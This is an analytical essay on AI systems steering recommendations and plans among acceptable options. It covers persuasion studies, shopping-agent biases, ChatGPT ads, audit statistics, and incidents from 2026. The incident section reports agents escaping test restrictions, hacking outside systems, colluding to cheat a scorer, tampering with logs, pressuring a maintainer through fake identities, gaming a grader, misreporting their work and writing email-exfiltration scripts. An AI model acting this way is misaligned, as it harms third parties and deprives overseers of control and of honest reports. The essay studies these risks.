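The council does much better if a different planner, one that wants the south, picks the southern site. If both planners know the council's ranking and each part of the city has half the sites, neither can win with a site when the other could offer one the council prefers. The site built is then, on average, at least as good as the council's second choice. This depends on the two planners wanting different things, which two copies of the same AI system may not.

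## Recommendations among acceptable products, repeated many times

An AI assistant that recommends books, toothpaste or hotels makes a much smaller choice than a city picking a hospital site, but it repeats that choice for millions of people. The planner is the assistant, or whoever gives it instructions. Each user reviews one recommendation. They can see the product and its price, would be content with any of several products, and lose little from a poor choice.

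### A chatbot with books to promote

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured how far an assistant can shift such choices. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Some readers used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. A program randomly marked one in five of the returned books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore as good as the others on average, and readers who chose at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

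Afterwards, the readers said whether they had noticed any promotion and, if so, which books they thought were promoted. The last column gives the share of the books each reader named that were sponsored, averaged across readers. Readers who noticed no promotion count as zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
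| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but telling the chatbot to promote them tripled their share. The five models didn't differ significantly. The labels had no significant effect either, although the experiment was designed to detect differences of about 10 points and could have missed a smaller benefit. Hiding the promotion reduced the chatbot's influence somewhat, but sponsored books still sold at twice the rate expected by chance.

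The persuading chatbots rarely invented facts. They wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, which they often mentioned with warnings. These warnings were more closely linked to people choosing the sponsored book than any form of praise was, though Salvi and colleagues could not show that the warnings caused the choice. A reader can check praise against a book's reviews, but is less likely to notice that the chatbot said very little about the other four books.

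Each reader could keep the book they had chosen or take a dollar instead, which gives some evidence of whether the sponsored books were acceptable to the people who chose them. About a third kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. They may have disliked the motive behind the recommendation, or realised that the chatbot had undersold the alternatives. Most of those who first kept their book still kept it after the disclosure, but this was one cheap purchase in one session, and most readers preferred the dollar in every condition.

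Sponsors can also use an assistant to sell something worse. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues gently nudged 23 models towards a sponsored flight, and most recommended it although it cost about twice as much. A traveller who approves that flight, but would refuse it after seeing the cheaper one, has made a mistake. They also tested four requests that users could add to their prompts. The strongest cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero on two OpenAI models. A table would expose an overpriced flight by putting the prices side by side. It would do less about a bias towards one of two equally good flights at the same price, since neither would look wrong.

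According to *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of 179 people by Tang and colleagues found that users often failed to recognise personalised ads in a chatbot's replies and sometimes preferred replies with undisclosed advertising.

### Shopping agents with habits of their own

A shopping agent is an AI system that picks a product and buys it for the user. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested three models in a mock online store that showed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions, varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick" at random. The agents had no sponsor and were told only to choose something that would suit a typical person.

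They used the choices to estimate each feature's effect separately. The table shows how often each model would pick from a given place if all eight products were identical, calculated from their estimates. If position had no effect, the top row would get 50% of the picks and each place 12.5%.

| Model | Top row | Top left | Most favoured place | Least favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 11% | 27% | 3% |
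| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 37% | 37% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 13% | 20% | 6% |

A store that knows which model a customer uses could therefore steer the purchase by rearranging the page. Telling the agents to ignore position did not significantly reduce its effect, and position still had a strong effect when they received a plain list of product data with no pictures. Agents were less likely to choose a product tagged "Sponsored" and more likely to choose one tagged "Overall Pick".

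Sellers can influence the agents too. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI system rewrite a product's description, the product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping model. The choice of model can make a larger difference. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models bought it about 25% of the time from the same selection.

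All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may favour different positions and products. These preferences can change without anyone intending it. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash moved its preference from the bottom row to the top and shifted sales substantially between products.

### How advertising in ChatGPT works

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT each week and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there. If one in twelve of those weekly users asked ChatGPT to choose between two similar products, it would make 100 million choices.

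EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) summarises how OpenAI's engineers described ChatGPT's ad system in October. The system turns the conversation into search queries for ads, and a language model nominates candidates. Other checks remove ads that are irrelevant, break the rules or have run out of budget. An auction then sets the placement and price, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's answer. In an example from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*, a user who asks about a trip to Yosemite and then about a brand of shoes might see an ad for hiking shoes.

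The highest bidder doesn't always win an ad placement in ChatGPT. OpenAI staff told AdExchanger for *How OpenAI Decides Which ChatGPT Ads To Show You* that the model choosing the ads evaluates whether an ad would be useful to the user before it factors in what the advertiser would pay. Whoever defines "useful" therefore still has some influence over which advertisers reach the user.

OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that "ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Its main grounds are that the advertising models and code are separate from those that write the answers, and that ads are labeled and appear apart from the answers. Some competitors took a stronger position early in 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI tests ads for ChatGPT users on Free and Go plans* reports that Anthropic had decided to keep its chatbot Claude free of ads, and that Demis Hassabis of Google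 DeepMind said there were no plans for ads in Gemini.

If OpenAI's account is accurate, its ads resemble the placement conditions in the book experiment more than the persuasion conditions, and placement shifted choices far less than persuasion did. But the format is changing. AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* describes a change from a shaded box with a prominent "sponsored" label to an ad with no box and a less noticeable label at the side. OpenAI responded that people "shouldn't have to guess whether something is an ad". In September it introduced Sponsored Agents, which users can chat with after clicking an ad and which draw on material the brand chooses (AdExchanger's *OpenAI Says Sponsored Chats Are The Future*). This makes the sponsor part of a conversation again, though only after the user clicks.

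Answers without ads can still be biased. The shopping agents had no sponsor, yet each model favoured some products and places over others.

### How a small shift adds up

Suppose an assistant recommends one of two equally good brands of toothpaste, A and B, and everyone agrees that each should get half of the recommendations. If the assistant picks A 55% of the time and users accept its advice, 100 million purchases include 55 million of A instead of 50 million. Someone who makes twenty purchases would expect eleven of A instead of ten, but almost certainly wouldn't notice the difference, because chance alone typically moves the number by about two.

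An auditor with records from many users can do better. In a sample of *n* independent choices with a true rate of 50%, A's share typically differs from 50% by about 0.5/√*n*, the standard error. Researchers usually treat a difference of two standard errors as significant. For a 5-point shift to be that large,

2 × 0.5/√*n* = 0.05, so *n* = 400

With 400 choices, the auditor would still miss the shift about half the time, because A's share in the sample is as likely to fall below 55% as above it. About 780 choices give him an 80% chance of detecting it, and 1,600 give him a 98% chance.

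| Shift from 50% | Sales moved in 100 million | Choices needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 million | 190 |
| 5 points | 5 million | 780 |
| 1 point | 1 million | 20,000 |
| 0.1 points | 100,000 | 2 million |
| 0.01 points | 10,000 | 200 million |

A shift one tenth as large takes a hundred times as many choices to detect. Detecting the shift in the last row would take more choices than there are. Even if the auditor had every record, a planner that moved 10,000 sales would escape notice about half the time. With all 100 million records, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a shift that moves about 14,000 sales. With only 10,000 records, he has the same chance only if the shift moves about 1.4 million sales.

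A shopper can easily detect a very large shift if he can find out which products are sponsored. The persuading chatbot in the book experiment raised the sponsored share from 20% to 61%. At 61%, a shopper who bought ten books would have an 85% chance of buying at least five sponsored ones, compared with 3% at the original rate.

The KL divergence used earlier for best-of-*n* sampling measures both the planner's influence over repeated choices and the average evidence those choices give an auditor, so the planner can't increase its total influence without also increasing the evidence against it. Raising the probability of an option from 50% to 55% has a divergence of 0.0072 bits per choice, or about 720,000 bits over 100 million choices. An auditor deciding between a rate of 50% and a rate of 55% has an average of 10 bits of evidence after about 1,400 choices, which means that the records are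 about a thousand times more likely under the higher rate.

### What the auditor has to know

These calculations assume that 50% is the right norm. If brand A is slightly better, or more often in stock, its fair share might be 52%. As with electoral maps, more data can't settle what the norm should be, and if people disagree about it by two points, 2 million steered sales could go undetected.

The auditor may also not know which product the planner favours. If he checks 1,000 pairs of equally good products at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will look suspicious by chance. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, he needs about 2,400 choices per pair instead of 780. Alternatively, he can look for favourites in half of the records and test them on the other half. Yudkowsky suggests this method for inferring an optimizer's ranking, and it suits repeated choices well.

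A planner can also hide a bias toward a product among some users by offsetting it among others. Suppose half of an assistant's users mention children. If the assistant recommends product A to 60% of those users and to 40% of the rest, A's overall share is 50%. An auditor will see the difference only by separating the two groups, and must then decide whether parents have a good reason to prefer A.

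Repeated records from one person also give the auditor less evidence than the same number of records from different people. If twenty people each buy their usual brand forty times, the auditor has 800 purchases but closer to 20 independent choices.

An auditor could avoid the dispute over which answers are fair by comparing two versions of the same assistant. OpenAI lets people on ChatGPT's free plan opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*). The auditor could ask accounts with and without ads the same product questions to test whether showing ads changes the answers. An 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference would require about 1,600 questions for each kind of account. The test would not reveal a preference that both kinds of account share, and test accounts might not receive the same answers as people with long chat histories.

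Records of real conversations would be better evidence, but OpenAI holds them. Search Engine Journal reports that the company doesn't plan to show advertisers the prompts behind their ads, only aggregate results. This protects users' privacy, and an outside auditor would need some other arrangement to see the conversations. Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026), in *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, discuss a large-scale analysis of who sees ChatGPT's ads, but detecting a tilt in its answers would require a separate test. Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits of the assistants' instructions and behaviour, and a mandatory separation between recommendations and commercial aims.

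### One large plan leaves no sample

If an AI planner tends to put hospitals in the north of a city 55% of the time instead of 50%, one hospital gives an auditor no useful evidence of the bias. Even if the planner always chose the north, an unbiased planner would make the same choice half the time. The council can study its plan for months, much longer than anyone would spend choosing a toothpaste, but it can't measure how often the planner favors the north from a single plan.

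The two cases also differ in who bears the consequences. People in the city live with the hospital's location, so some of them have a reason to question it. The buyer of brand A gets toothpaste as good as brand B, and the loss falls on B's makers, who don't review his purchase. Millions of informed approvals can therefore move a lot of money without giving any of the buyers a reason to complain.

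If many cities used the same AI system to plan a total of 800 hospitals, an auditor could check whether one contractor won more often than it should. The auditor would need an outcome that means the same thing in every city and a baseline for how often the contractor should win. The cities might also finish many of the hospitals before the auditor had enough cases.

A good record on small choices is also weak evidence about large ones. An assistant could recommend toothpaste without tilt a hundred million times and steer only when a government asks it to choose a supplier for its computer systems. Including that one decision with the toothpaste records would not change the overall rate, and an auditor who examined it separately would have a sample of one.

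## Steering by choice compared with plans that are harmful outright

An auditor who can't tell whether a single hospital plan reflects the planner's own tastes may be more worried that the planner designed it to do damage. A harmful plan might include a hidden way for outsiders to shut down the hospital's equipment, and it succeeds only if reviewers don't notice the danger. As long as such plans can pass review, how the planner chooses among good plans may not deserve much attention.

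### Comparing the expected losses

Let *p* be the chance that the planner proposes a harmful plan, *m* the chance that reviewers miss it, and *D* the damage it would do. Let *s* be the chance that the planner steers, and *G* the average gap in value, to the people affected, between its pick and an unsteered acceptable plan. Then

expected loss from harmful plans = *p* × *m* × *D*

expected loss from steering = *s* × *G*

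Suppose the planner has a 5% chance of proposing a harmful hospital plan, reviewers miss 10% of such plans, and the damage would be $2 billion. The expected loss from harmful plans is then $10 million. Suppose also that the forty acceptable sites differ in value to the city with a standard deviation of $18.5 million. If these values and the planner's ratings of the sites are normally distributed, the site it rates highest will score about 2.16 standard deviations above its average rating. If the ratings have a correlation of 0.1 with harm to the city, that site costs the city an expected 2.16 × 0.1 × $18.5 million, or about $4 million, more than an average site. If the planner steers half the time, the expected loss from steering is about $2 million.

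| Case | Loss from harmful plans | Loss from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss 10% of harmful plans | $10 million | $2 million |
| Reviewers miss 1% | $1 million | $2 million |
| Reviewers miss 10%, and the planner's ranking is the reverse of the city's | $10 million | $20 million |

Only the miss rate differs between the first two rows, and the losses would be equal at a miss rate of 2%. In the last row, steering causes the larger loss even though review is poor, because the planner aims for the acceptable site that is worst for the city.

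The value of *m* must be the miss rate for the plans this planner would submit. A planner that searches for its reviewers' mistakes might get a harmful plan through 63% of the time, as in the earlier example of a thousand tries. The first loss would then be $63 million. For a planner that could cause a global catastrophe, *D* is so large that the first loss is much larger than the loss from steering even when *p* and *m* are tiny, unless steering could lead to the same catastrophe.

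### Losses that approval limits

If people approve only plans they really find acceptable, steering can make them worse off by at most the difference between the best acceptable plan and the worst. Even the worst leaves them no worse off than if they had refused. The damage from harmful plans has no such limit. But if refusing would lead to a terrible outcome, even a very bad plan could be acceptable, so steering could still leave people much worse off than the best plan would.

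People also encounter this kind of influence every day. A doctor picks one of three equally effective drugs, and an architect picks one of hundreds of layouts that would satisfy the client. Few patients or clients mind, but many professions have rules about disclosing payments from suppliers, which suggests that people don't always consider the influence harmless. Doctors' and architects' preferences also vary, so they partly cancel out across a country, whereas one AI system may apply the same preferences for millions of users.

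Limited effort is another reason to address harmful plans first. In the first row of the table, halving the miss rate saves $5 million, while ending the planner's steering altogether saves $2 million.

Simon Fischer, who proposed the hash method, comes close to this view. He argued in the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer* that if an output serves only the user's goal, people have "basically gotten rid of the superintelligent adversary". Stuart Armstrong was similarly unworried by an oracle with "three bits or so" of influence. Neither estimated the two losses.

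### Losses that better review leaves in place

Only the formula for the loss from harmful plans includes the miss rate, so that loss shrinks as reviewers improve, while the loss from steering stays the same. The loss from steering may even grow, because a planner that expects reviewers to catch a harmful plan can pursue the same aim by choosing among acceptable ones. Reviewers also have no grounds to refuse a good plan that the planner picked for its own reasons, and approving it doesn't teach them anything about the planner, as catching a harmful plan would.

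A planner can also favour plans that make later steering easier. Suppose each hospital, road and school plan makes the city slightly more dependent on the planner's software. This makes the next plan harder to refuse, so the council will accept a wider range of plans. If the gap starts at $4 million and grows by 10% with each decision, twenty steered decisions cost the city $229 million instead of $80 million. Fifty cost about $4.7 billion, more than twice the damage from the harmful plan, although every plan was acceptable when the council approved it. The 10% is invented, and the council could stop the growth by refusing plans that increase its dependence. But a limit on the loss from each plan doesn't usefully limit the loss from a long series.

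The limit on a single plan also fails if reviewers misjudge its long-run effects. This may technically count as reviewer error, but people may not find out for decades. If long-run effects have heavy tails like those in the earlier comparison, a planner that can foresee them might find a plan 14 standard deviations from the average among a thousand that look equally good to the council.

Gwern's example of two databases showed how a routine choice could decide whether an AI system leaks. Gwern holds that "even a tiny trace of malicious optimization here can still have large effects". How large the effects can be depends on what fraction of acceptable plans are dangerous to begin with. One free binary choice can at most double the probability of an outcome. If one acceptable plan in a million leads to disaster, doubling the probability adds another one in a million, but if half of them do,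 doubling makes disaster certain. Much of Gwern's disagreement with Fischer is therefore about how common dangerous plans are.

### What the incidents of 2026 show about current systems

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to have no contact with the internet or, in most cases, with one another. They got around both restrictions and searched other companies' systems for answers. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on an improvised message board.

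The research organisations METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and developed a cheat for the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the effort was pointless because its scorer didn't check how an agent had found the answer.

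These agents didn't submit plans for approval, so the attack gives little direct evidence about how often reviewers miss a harmful one. It does show that a capable system under pressure to succeed may take harmful steps that nobody asked for, so *p* isn't negligible. It also shows how easily people can misread what they see. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't understand its significance. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the state of California alleges that a monitoring tool flagged a search for vulnerabilities on 27 June and that the company took this for part of the test. Such a mistake would be easy to make, because unauthorised hacking looks much like the assigned work in a hacking test.

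Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had its own incident during a cybersecurity exercise. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, giving them internet access and switching off some safety filters. AISI's August *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about a fifth, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35.

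In one of these cases, a Mythos 5 agent submitted a change containing malicious code for review by a public software project, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It also warned against generalising, because in some runs the instructions wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, and because AISI couldn't be certain when the agents knew that they were acting on real people.

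Bad work passed review in a case that OpenAI noticed only when it went back over old records while investigating the July attack. An agent in training had to recreate a software package, but it got hold of the original and copied it into its submission. The reviewer, an automatic grader, made an error and gave the submission a high reward.

In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and misreported what it had and hadn't done. The misreporting matters most for plan review,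 because a reviewer often has little information except the planner's description.

More cases have since emerged. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two incidents critical in October but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges at least 80 losses of control during testing, of which OpenAI had made 27 public. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety, according to Inc. Russia. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). Of these cases, this is the closest to a harmful plan that exists only as text.

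In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators of the July attack called it "a major warning shot" and wrote that it "might be the last one we get". Agents have repeatedly tried things that no informed reviewer would approve, and their developers have sometimes taken months to find out. For current systems, this record supports making outright harmful plans a higher priority than steering by choice.

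Incident records can't show how often AI systems steer among acceptable plans, however, because nobody would report that as an incident. The security company Manifold lists 59 public cases in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator didn't intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A planner that proposes a northern hospital site for its own reasons does none of these things, so the absence of such steering from both lists is no evidence that it is rare.

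Public information is limited even about open breaches. Companies took a median of 70 days to disclose the incidents in Manifold's ledger and fully explained the root cause of only 24% of them. OpenAI has a pilot programme that gives outside researchers access to its models and training data, which may lead to a search for subtler misconduct. Inc. Russia reports that one participant, Apollo Research, will look for signs of sabotage, including attempts to hide unwanted behaviour, but only in models and training periods agreed in advance. That search could miss a planner that steers by choosing among acceptable plans, because such steering might involve no hidden behaviour.

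OpenAI found that some agents in the July attack stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. A planner with the same habit would tend to favour acceptable plans that gave it more access, so its steering could compound. But behaviour in a hacking test is weak evidence about how a system would plan a hospital.

### Whether a planner that never acts is an agent

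The agents in July took actions themselves, whereas a planner under review only supplies text. Some people doubt that this makes much difference. They argue that if nobody acts on a system's answers, the system is useless, and if somebody does, it is as much an agent as one that acts directly.

The usual reply is that agents are dangerous because they select their outputs to bring about a particular result, even when people try to prevent it. An oracle that simply reports the truth doesn't do this. Suppose the council asks for forecasts of the travel time to each of the forty sites and intends to build where journeys are shortest. It then announces that it will build where they are longest. A truthful oracle gives the same forty forecasts as before, and the hospital ends up somewhere else. An agent that wants the hospital in the north changes its forecasts so that a northern site wins under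 either rule. (This sets aside forecasts that alter what they predict.)

A request for a plan is a harder case, because a plan isn't true or false. The system has to rank plans by what would happen if people followed them, so its answer depends on how people would respond, even if it has no aims of its own. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* imagined asking an oracle for the plan most likely to beat a chess grandmaster. The oracle tells the player to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, then come back for another plan. The grandmaster concludes that the player knows about his affair, and loses on purpose. The player has approved and carried out a blackmail threat without recognising it.

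Someone who follows an instruction to come back for a new plan after every step lets the system respond to events almost as an agent would. A single plan written in advance can adapt only in ways it already provides for, though opinions differ on how much safer that makes it. Using a random draw to determine how the system's answers affect the world would weaken the link between what it selects and what happens, but most people who ask for a plan, or for code to run a robot, intend to use exactly what they get.

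Another commenter, apparently the AI researcher Richard Ngo, treated agency as a matter of degree. He suggested it means something close to being better at taking over the world than at other tasks. Because evolution selected strongly for agency in humans, he expected machines to be able to beat people at many intellectual tasks while being much less agentic. He hoped the first systems capable of groundbreaking science would also be much less agentic than people. A third commenter thought this unlikely for a task such as building a company in a competitive industry, because a system that can outwit competitors is close to realising that it could outwit people in general.

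The claim that plan-suppliers are agents therefore seems wrong for systems that give truthful forecasts and closer to right for systems that write plans, especially when people return for one plan after another. But a system that carries out its own plans has more influence than one that only writes them. If the council lets the planner run the hospital project, the planner also decides everything the approved plan left open, such as the order of the work and which suppliers to use, possibly without submitting those choices to anyone.
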